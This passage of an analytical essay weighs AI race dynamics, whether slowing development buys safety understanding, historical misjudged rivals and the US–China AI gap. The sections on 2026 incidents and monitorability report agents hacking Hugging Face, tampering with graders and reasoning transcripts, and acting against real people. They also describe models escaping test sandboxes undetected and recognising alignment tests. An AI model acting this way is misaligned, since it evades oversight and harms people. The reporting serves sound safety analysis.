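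Grace argued that simple models leave out much of the real situation. The right choice depends on how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second and how others respond. People can also talk to each other, make commitments, check whether others keep them and ask governments for rules. She warned that talk of an arms race serves researchers and investors who want fame and money. She wrote that it may not matter much for most people whether Meta beats Microsoft.

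Her last point is much stronger for companies than for countries, because somebody who fears a permanent Chinese dictatorship cares a great deal about who reaches the shore first. The ice analogy also depends on whether Bob is already running. If he isn't, sprinting creates most of the danger and may make him run too. If he is, and nothing will stop him, walking won't keep the ice from breaking, and the situation is close to Tan's. Grace's essay is therefore most persuasive as a case for trying to stop Bob before anyone runs.

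### How people behave in a race for money

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

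Each participant played a technology company racing against one other company. In every round, each company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The table shows what the player earned in each round, in units worth two pence.

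| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever had taken the most steps at the end won 100 units, or £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and it was proportionally lower for one who had chosen Unsafe less often.

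In the two riskier groups, players would have earned more if both had played safe. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 27 units if the maximum risk was 60%, and about 7 if it was 90%. But a player could beat a rival who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe just once. With the 60% maximum, that player would take a risk of about 7% to win the whole prize.

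After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group differed from the other two by a statistically significant amount, but the researchers added it after seeing earlier results.

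The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The odds were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high as after the rival chose Safe. A participant who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 65% to 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. This is the most direct evidence that one competitor's speeding up encourages another to do the same, but the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after their planned tests had failed. They also caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the rival's last move.

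The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was the opposite, with more risk-taking when they were ahead.

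The game differs from an AI race in ways that could change how people respond. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt the rival. Someone who expects to suffer from a rival's mistake might be keener to stop the rival than to copy it, or might decide, as in Tan's model, that they have nothing left to lose by racing. Participants also saw every choice their rival made, whereas AI companies can hide what they are building. Participants played for £2 and could not talk to each other, make promises or ask a government to intervene.

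An experiment like this can show that people tend to match a rival's risks even when both would earn more by being careful, and that a larger risk may not stop them. It can't establish how strongly the head of an AI company would respond to a competitor's new model, because that person answers to investors and a board, has months instead of two minutes to decide, and may believe that the rival's success would itself be a disaster. A better test of proposals for pacing would let players inspect each other or agree on a common limit, and make one player's accident harm everyone.

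## Whether extra time produces understanding

Slowing an AI race makes the result safer only if developers learn something useful in the time they gain. This is an assumption in Bostrom's and Gan's models, where the modeller chooses the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. The real rate depends on what researchers are short of, which could be time, people and computing power, or AI models advanced enough to be worth studying.

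### Three sources of understanding

Some knowledge comes only with calendar time. If a fault appears only after an AI has worked inside a company for a year, nobody can find it in a month, however many people look. Training a researcher or setting up a good testing institute also takes years. Some of the insights in Yudkowsky's long chain would also come only with time.

Other knowledge depends on effort, since more researchers with more computing power can try more ideas at once. Some depends on access to stronger models, because nobody can study how a model deceives people until a model is able to deceive them.

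Suppose developers will have a model worth studying in five years and will launch its dangerous successor a year later. If they delay by a year now, the model arrives in year six and the launch comes in year seven, which still leaves one year to study the model. If they delay by a year after the model exists, they have two years to study it. If knowledge grows with calendar time, the two delays are equally good, because both put the launch in year seven. If knowledge comes from studying the model, only the later delay helps.

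If developers in the same example build the model two years sooner and still wait a year before launching it, they have four years before launch instead of six, but still have a full year with the model. Bostrom's advice to move quickly at first and pause before launch therefore depends on stronger models being the main source of understanding.

If the problem is too little effort, a company may not need to wait, because it can move engineers from building models to studying them. This has limits, since new people take time to become useful and some experiments can't start until others finish.

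Extra time also helps the people who make AI more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Anthropic's warning that companies could use a limit on pretraining to find better ways to train. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If a year produced a slightly better safety test and a much more efficient training method, safety would be further behind capabilities than before.

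### Amodei's case for a late slowdown

Amodei's argument for pacing relies mostly on researchers having stronger models to study. In his September essay, he wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

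The comparison with bacteria somewhat understates the value of early research. Biologists learned a great deal about human genes from bacteria, and methods developed on weak models may also work on strong ones. But it is hard to see how anyone could have learned from a 2023 model why a large group of agents would turn to hacking.

A more awkward problem is that next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. Anyone who accepted Amodei's reasoning in 2023 could use it again now to justify building one more generation before slowing down. To answer this, he has to argue that the dangerous behaviour already exists in forms mild enough to study safely. That gives a rough rule of slowing down once such behaviour appears, although different developers would apply it at different times.

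Amodei doesn't quantify "greatly", and how much the risk falls depends on how fast safety research works. Two years of research would lower a 20% risk to about 16% if it removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and to 5% if it halved the risk each year.

### What the 2026 incidents taught

The clearest recent case of AI behaviour that developers did not understand in advance is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei describes the agents as acting like a fanatically devoted collective. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to interfere with the "grader" that scored their work.

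Their interest in the grader is an example of reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever scores well instead of the goal the score is supposed to measure. Reward-seeking makes safety tests hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well to win a grader's approval can get the same results as one that would behave well anyway. The difference might appear only when the model thinks the grader wants something else or isn't there.

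In principle, the incident gave researchers the sort of material that Amodei wants them to study. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how little they could do with it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, which the agents had looked for ways to alter. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined what was happening inside the model. More time would not have fixed this, because the investigators needed access to the model.

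Part of the failure had little to do with understanding. According to OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, the monitoring system the company now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was not running at the time. If OpenAI is right, it could have stopped the agents without knowing why they misbehaved.

During a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, agents acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It reported the incident in August and was ready to resume most of the work by October 1.

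A delay of weeks was therefore enough to improve containment. That is progress, and a developer in a close race might have skipped the work. But containment limits the damage from a system that people don't understand, and it may stop working when the system becomes more capable.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, is the research that comes closest to understanding in the full sense. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break models down into parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic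 Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) described as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Both teams still look inside models. Lindsey says that they need interpretability more than before, to find out why models misbehave and to catch misbehaviour as it happens. Anthropic's researchers have had some success translating a model's internal activity into text, and the company runs monitors based on such tools. These monitors are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

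One of these tools, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model is using partway through its work. It estimates how small changes in the model's activity at one stage would affect later stages, and averages the result over many places in a text. Some of those places contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that sorts the activity into groups and largely discards those that give poor readings. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present this as an early result. A few more researchers can make this kind of progress without waiting for a stronger model. The public demonstration runs on a fairly small model that anyone can download.

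In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team began with another partial success, Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested. Researchers can sometimes answer a narrow question like this without being able to explain the whole model. But the DeepMind team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working as agents through long chains of reasoning.

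An extra year or two is therefore unlikely to produce anything like the manual that the Chernobyl operators had, but it would probably produce better partial tools. Some slower projects might also be worth starting again, because a team that plans 18 months ahead would plan 42 months ahead if it expected two more years.

### Models that are harder to oversee

For now, developers mostly monitor their agents from outside, using another AI to read each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents evidence that this monitoring is becoming less reliable.

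AISI first measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, earlier models solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can miss any reasoning the model doesn't write out.

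In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer one that AISI did not identify. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% leaves out, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested it without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The results show that a monitor can become less effective simply because the models improve, but they don't mean that Mythos would try to escape in ordinary use.

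Between May and December 2026, researchers learned more about how AI oversight might weaken, but the problem also got worse. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), published in May, used interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight might weaken. The technical report that followed in December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated.

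Tests before release have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises an alignment test can behave well for as long as the test lasts. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell them apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

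Stronger models give researchers more to study but make some research methods less useful, which complicates the case for saving a delay for as late as possible. An extra year with today's models, which still write down much of their reasoning, might teach researchers more than an extra year with models that rarely need to.

### AI as a safety researcher

Many developers hope that AI will do much of the safety research. If they are right, a late pause would be far more useful than an early one, because AI could do years' worth of research in each month of the pause.

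How much AI speeds up safety research depends on the parts of the work it can't do. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the remaining 20% at their old speed. Research that used to take 100 days would then take 28, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the research would still take 20 days.

One encouraging result comes from Anthropic, which has a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would match everyone in the programme at finding these weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system and met the goal on October 6, nearly three months early.

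AI models did poorly when METR tested them on less clear-cut work. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In METR's original tests, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

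The likely explanation is that developers can easily train a model on work that a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs or getting around a safeguard. But whether an evaluation measures the right thing is a matter of judgement, as is much of alignment research. A reward-seeking model might also produce flawed work that looks convincing to the people who grade it. They would need to understand the subject well enough to notice the flaws, which limits how much of the work they can hand over.

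If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, the gap between them grows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at the capability side. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself is probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

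If capabilities do advance twice as fast and safety research 1.3 times as fast, developers would get only 65% as much safety work for each step in capability as before. They would have to slow capabilities by 35% to restore the old balance. The 1.3 is only an illustration, because there is much less evidence about safety research than about capabilities.

Anthropic gave METR unusual access, but outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research became fully automated. METR now thinks that such an acceleration has begun.

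### How fast capabilities are moving

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, gives a more dramatic figure. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these results for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The new rate is about seven times the old one, so six months bring as much improvement as three and a half years did before.

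This does not mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica notes that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't affect the loss. The indexes also haven't shown the sudden change that appears in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that some models benefit more than others from being able to write longer answers.

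Some readers doubt that AI caused the acceleration at all. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that when it succeeded, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, on computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, a small compute overhang at a single company produced the kind of jump that critics of a long pause predict.

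*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, makes a similar point about Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit the first change to AI doing research, so the second may also have come from reinforcement learning on a larger scale. Consistent with this, an earlier analysis by the research group Epoch AI found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, though one of its four measures showed none.

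How best to slow down depends on which explanation is right. If the acceleration was a single jump, one well-timed delay could let safety research catch up. If AI is speeding up its own development, the gap will open again after every delay, and developers would need a lasting limit such as the one Amodei proposes. Under either explanation, people trying to understand the latest models have so far had less time with each one.

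### Signs that safety knowledge is keeping up

OpenAI has proposed limits that would tie progress in AI capabilities to progress in understanding AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's version, in which companies would base the limits partly on loss and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

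The milestones will be harder to choose than the limits. A count of safety papers or safety staff would show effort, and a clean set of test results would show little if the model could recognise the tests. Several other results would be more convincing:

- Before training a model, developers write down how they expect it to behave in unfamiliar situations, and outside evaluators later find that they were right.
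- Outsiders secretly train a harmful aim into a model, and the company's safety team finds it without a hint.
- Monitors catch at least as many staged escapes by each new model as by the last one, even when the model writes down little of its reasoning.
- After a real incident, investigators identify the cause, developers remove it, and the behaviour does not return in conditions that the model takes to be real.

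The results would also have to come quickly enough. If explaining one model's behaviour takes a year and a new model arrives every four months, the fourth model will be in use by the time researchers have explained the first. What they learned will help with the fourth only if it behaves like the first. In AISI's sandbox results, which are the nearest thing to a current score on any of these tests, the monitors did worse against recent models than against earlier ones.

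## Whether the feared rival is real and close

The argument for racing holds only if a rival is close enough to win and its winning would lead to a worse outcome. Governments have often had to judge this without seeing their rival's work. Twice in the twentieth century, American officials thought a rival was much closer than it was.

### The German bomb

In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that Germany might start dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have its own. As the historian Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Compton had no access to intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German scientists knew as much as his own team did. American fear of a German bomb peaked at about this time, as the United States moved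 from research to building a bomb.

Germany was moving away from building a bomb. According to the Deutsches Museum, the German army's weapons office decided that nuclear research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. In the same month as Compton's warning, Werner Heisenberg, who led the German research, told a military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the bomb idea to that meeting, although work on a reactor continued.

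Compton was right that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. But the Germans thought a bomb would be harder and riskier to build than the Americans did. They also thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed, so they made the opposite mistake and dismissed a real rival.

The Allies took more than two years to learn that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no progress. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this as final while there was still reason for doubt. In November 1944, a scientific team following the Allied armies found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

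His standard of proof was almost impossible to meet, because the British could report that they saw no bomb project but couldn't prove that none existed. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since even a small chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to be close to finishing. He asked to leave the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers accused him of spying. Their evidence collapsed, but they forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

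Wellerstein writes that no other scientist at Los Alamos left for this reason. When Rotblat asked some of them why they stayed, they most often said they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral objection and were content to let others decide how to use their work. According to the CERN Courier, many also began to fear a postwar nuclear arms race.

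A developer that plans to slow down if its rival turns out to be weak would probably face pressure to keep going. Its staff would want to see the result, its investors would want their money back, and someone would have identified another rival as a threat.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many of these missiles the Soviets would have. The table gives some of their estimates.

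| Date of estimate | Period covered | Soviet missile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles possible |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| October 1963 | October 1963 | 105–120 |

Even the September 1961 figure was somewhat high, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The Soviet Union had only four launchers, all at one base, for its first missile, which was too cumbersome to use in large numbers. That count comes from *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963), which the US State Department later published.

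The agencies knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about production. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but military planners needed them. They also decided that having no evidence of launch sites did not mean there were none, much as Groves had reasoned about the German bomb. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting in 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles.

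Some of the estimators had an interest in the answer. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird compare the armed services' 1960 forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have by mid-1961. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, expected about 200, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. In September 1961, when the other agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers, the Air Force's intelligence chief still believed there had been about 50. In his dissent in the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), he counted the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as evidence that it had the missiles.

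Satellite photographs settled the matter. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Over the next year, satellites showed that many suspected launch sites contained no missiles. The United States was ahead by 1961, and probably had been since 1959. By the time it found out, it had already started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union.

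The Soviet rival was nevertheless real, and it built a large missile force, only later and with better missiles. Once American analysts could see the launch sites, they forecast the force's growth fairly well. In September 1961 they expected 75–125 launchers by the middle of 1963, close to the number they counted that October.

The Soviet Union had also won the first stage of this race, by testing a missile and launching a satellite first. The United States still put missiles into service in 1959 and built up its force well before the Soviet Union did. The early Soviet win therefore brought prestige but no lasting military lead. Someone who expects AI to help build its own successors can reply that the cases differ, because a missile doesn't help build the next one.

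### How much the old cases prove

These two mistakes can't show how often fears about a rival are wrong, since people remember them largely because they were mistakes. A fear can also be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. Wellerstein thinks American fears were arguably justified until 1942, when the United States and Germany were in similar positions. Even a small chance that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first may have been enough reason to start the Manhattan Project.

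The cases are better evidence about what happens after a race begins. In both, officials kept believing in the rival after the evidence for it had weakened, and people who wanted a large programme helped judge whether the country needed one.

A developer that is unsure how close its rival is needs to consider what happens if it hurries unnecessarily. In the earlier example, speeding up added three percentage points to each developer's risk but lowered the total risk by one point, because the careful developer won more often. If the rival is far behind, the careful developer would have won anyway, so hurrying only adds three points of risk. With those numbers, hurrying is worthwhile only if there is more than a 75% chance that the rival is close. It may be better to first spend money on finding out how close the rival is.

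### Why OpenAI started

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about starting an AI laboratory. He thought stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email, released during Musk's lawsuit against Altman, appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later, Altman described the laboratory's mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement".

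The case against Google was close to the full race argument, but it was more about power than carelessness. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind, Google's AI company, won, because he thought its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world. DeepMind was not obviously indifferent to safety. Its co-founder Shane Legg had been discussing how AI might kill everyone since at least 2008.

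Musk also thought DeepMind might be close. He guessed that its chance of building such an AI would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. DeepMind didn't build one in that time, which was the likely outcome if the chance was about 10%. Musk added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." This is good advice when the only risk is spending too much, but an AI developer that overestimates its rival may also cut its safety work for no reason.

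In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court records warned Musk that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, and sent him Scott Alexander's essay on open AI development. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. The plan to become less open addressed Alexander's fear that a careless developer would copy OpenAI's discoveries, but not the danger that a new competitor would make everyone hurry.

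### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI addressed that danger in its charter, which it first published in April 2018, according to Willison. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about a race late in AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI might do this once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

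If every developer kept such a promise, only one project would remain in the last and most dangerous stage. The leader could then pause to study its system without losing to the others, and their researchers could help.

But OpenAI would be the one deciding whether the other project was safe enough and close enough, and it would want to win. It would also have to know how far a secretive competitor had got. And the promise applies only if the other project gets that close before OpenAI does, so it might not help in a race between evenly matched projects. The same charter states that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone can't give it enough influence.

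OpenAI later used the promise as a reason to trust the company. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, along with a limit on shareholders' profits, as a way of giving OpenAI good incentives. Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That allows for a joint pause, but OpenAI could return to competing afterwards.

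### Why Anthropic entered

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei recalled that he had trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. He soon began to worry about the risks and whether he should work in the field at all. He decided that a careful company could make AI safer across the industry, so that the total risk would be lower than if the company did not exist.

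Altman and Amodei both assumed that others would build advanced AI anyway. Altman's 2015 argument was about who would finish first, while Amodei's can work even if Anthropic never finishes first, provided that other companies copy its safety practices. Amodei's account is weaker evidence of the founders' motives than the OpenAI emails, because he wrote it years later, while leading a company that critics were accusing of racing.

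### Whether the new companies replaced anyone

None of these new laboratories eliminated the one its founders worried about. Google still develops some of the leading models, and OpenAI continued after Anthropic's founders left. Musk later started xAI, another competitor.

A newcomer can partly replace an existing developer, though, by taking staff and money that would have gone to it. The emails contain some evidence of this. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's planned pay of $175,000 each by $100,000. OpenAI was competing for people DeepMind wanted, which might have slowed DeepMind down. But the two companies were also starting to bid up pay, which attracts more people to the whole field.

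A careful newcomer reduces risk more by replacing a competitor than by joining the race. Suppose two companies are equally likely to win, and each has a 40% risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins. If a newcomer with a 20% risk replaces one of them, the total risk falls to 30%. If it joins them as a third equal competitor, the total falls to about 33%, as long as nobody hurries. But if the extra competition adds more than about seven percentage points to everyone's risk, the total rises above the original 40%.

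Several kinds of evidence could help to tell which happened:

- If the older companies increased their spending or released models sooner after the newcomer arrived, it probably added to the race.
- If most of its researchers and investors would otherwise have gone to a less careful developer, it partly replaced that developer.
- If rivals adopted its safety practices sooner than they would have anyway, it reduced their risk as well as its own.
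- If it stopped for several months and the others slowed down too, it had been setting the pace.

No published measurement settles whether the rivals that OpenAI or Anthropic fear are real and close. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show whether rivals would respond. It is also hard to know what Google would have done without competitors. Google might have taken more time, or faced less public pressure to be careful.

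### How far behind China is

The leading American AI companies are now very close to each other. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on its index of AI capabilities. But when its staff graded the models on tasks from their own work, OpenAI's model scored 17 points lower than Anthropic's, so models that tie on an index can still differ greatly in what they can do.

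China is the rival most American supporters of racing have in mind. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The gap has probably narrowed since. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Epoch AI estimated that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In September, Mozilla also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

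Even on a single index, the size of the gap depends on the method. Epoch's four-month lag corresponded to a difference of eight points. But another Epoch AI analysis found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains one reason for such discrepancies. Models come out every few weeks or months and rarely have the same score. An analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all the scores, and each comparison gives a different lag.

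Other estimates use percentages, which make the gap sound smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence used a different measure and found that the gap had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These percentages don't measure how long China would take to catch up. A model that scores 94% on a test might need a month or a year to reach 97%.

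As with the missile gap, some of those measuring have an interest in the result. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state. A forum discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* was based on an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One commenter pointed out that only the US government could run some of the tests on which American models did best. The commenter's preferred explanation for these results was that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, which private tests would expose. But an unfriendly reader could suspect the evaluators of favouring their own side.

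Excitement about a new model can also distort estimates of the gap. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to weeks. Two months later, Mozilla published its estimate of four months.

Most of the estimates given in months put China four to eight months behind the United States. China is therefore a much closer rival than Germany was by 1944, when Germany had only a small nuclear research programme, and the American lead is shorter than the one to three years Aschenbrenner hoped for. Chinese developers are much easier to observe than Soviet missile bases were, because anyone can download and test their published models. But the estimates leave out anything either country has built and not released.

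A rival six months behind would not necessarily overtake a leader that stopped for six months. Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones, so if American progress stopped, theirs might slow down too. In that case, American companies could pause for longer than their current lead without being overtaken. But Chinese developers can also lead on their own. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself.

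### What China is trying to build

A country can stay close behind in AI without trying to reach superintelligence first. Bloomberg Intelligence found that American companies use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as they can, while Chinese companies aim for efficiency and may give up some performance. That fits the "fast follow" strategy Alexander described. But companies that can't buy enough chips have to be efficient whatever their aims, so the Chinese companies' efficiency is only weak evidence that they aren't trying to reach superintelligence first.

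Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal in a speech in September 2025. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, published a month earlier, was mainly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. The speech and the plan suggest that some Chinese developers are racing while the state cares more about using AI, though a public plan would not necessarily mention a secret project.

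China's open-weight models are another clue. A government that expected the first superintelligence to give it permanent control of the world would have little reason to let its companies publish their best work for Americans to copy. Such a government might still allow this for now, to help its companies win customers and catch up, and stop them once they were ahead.

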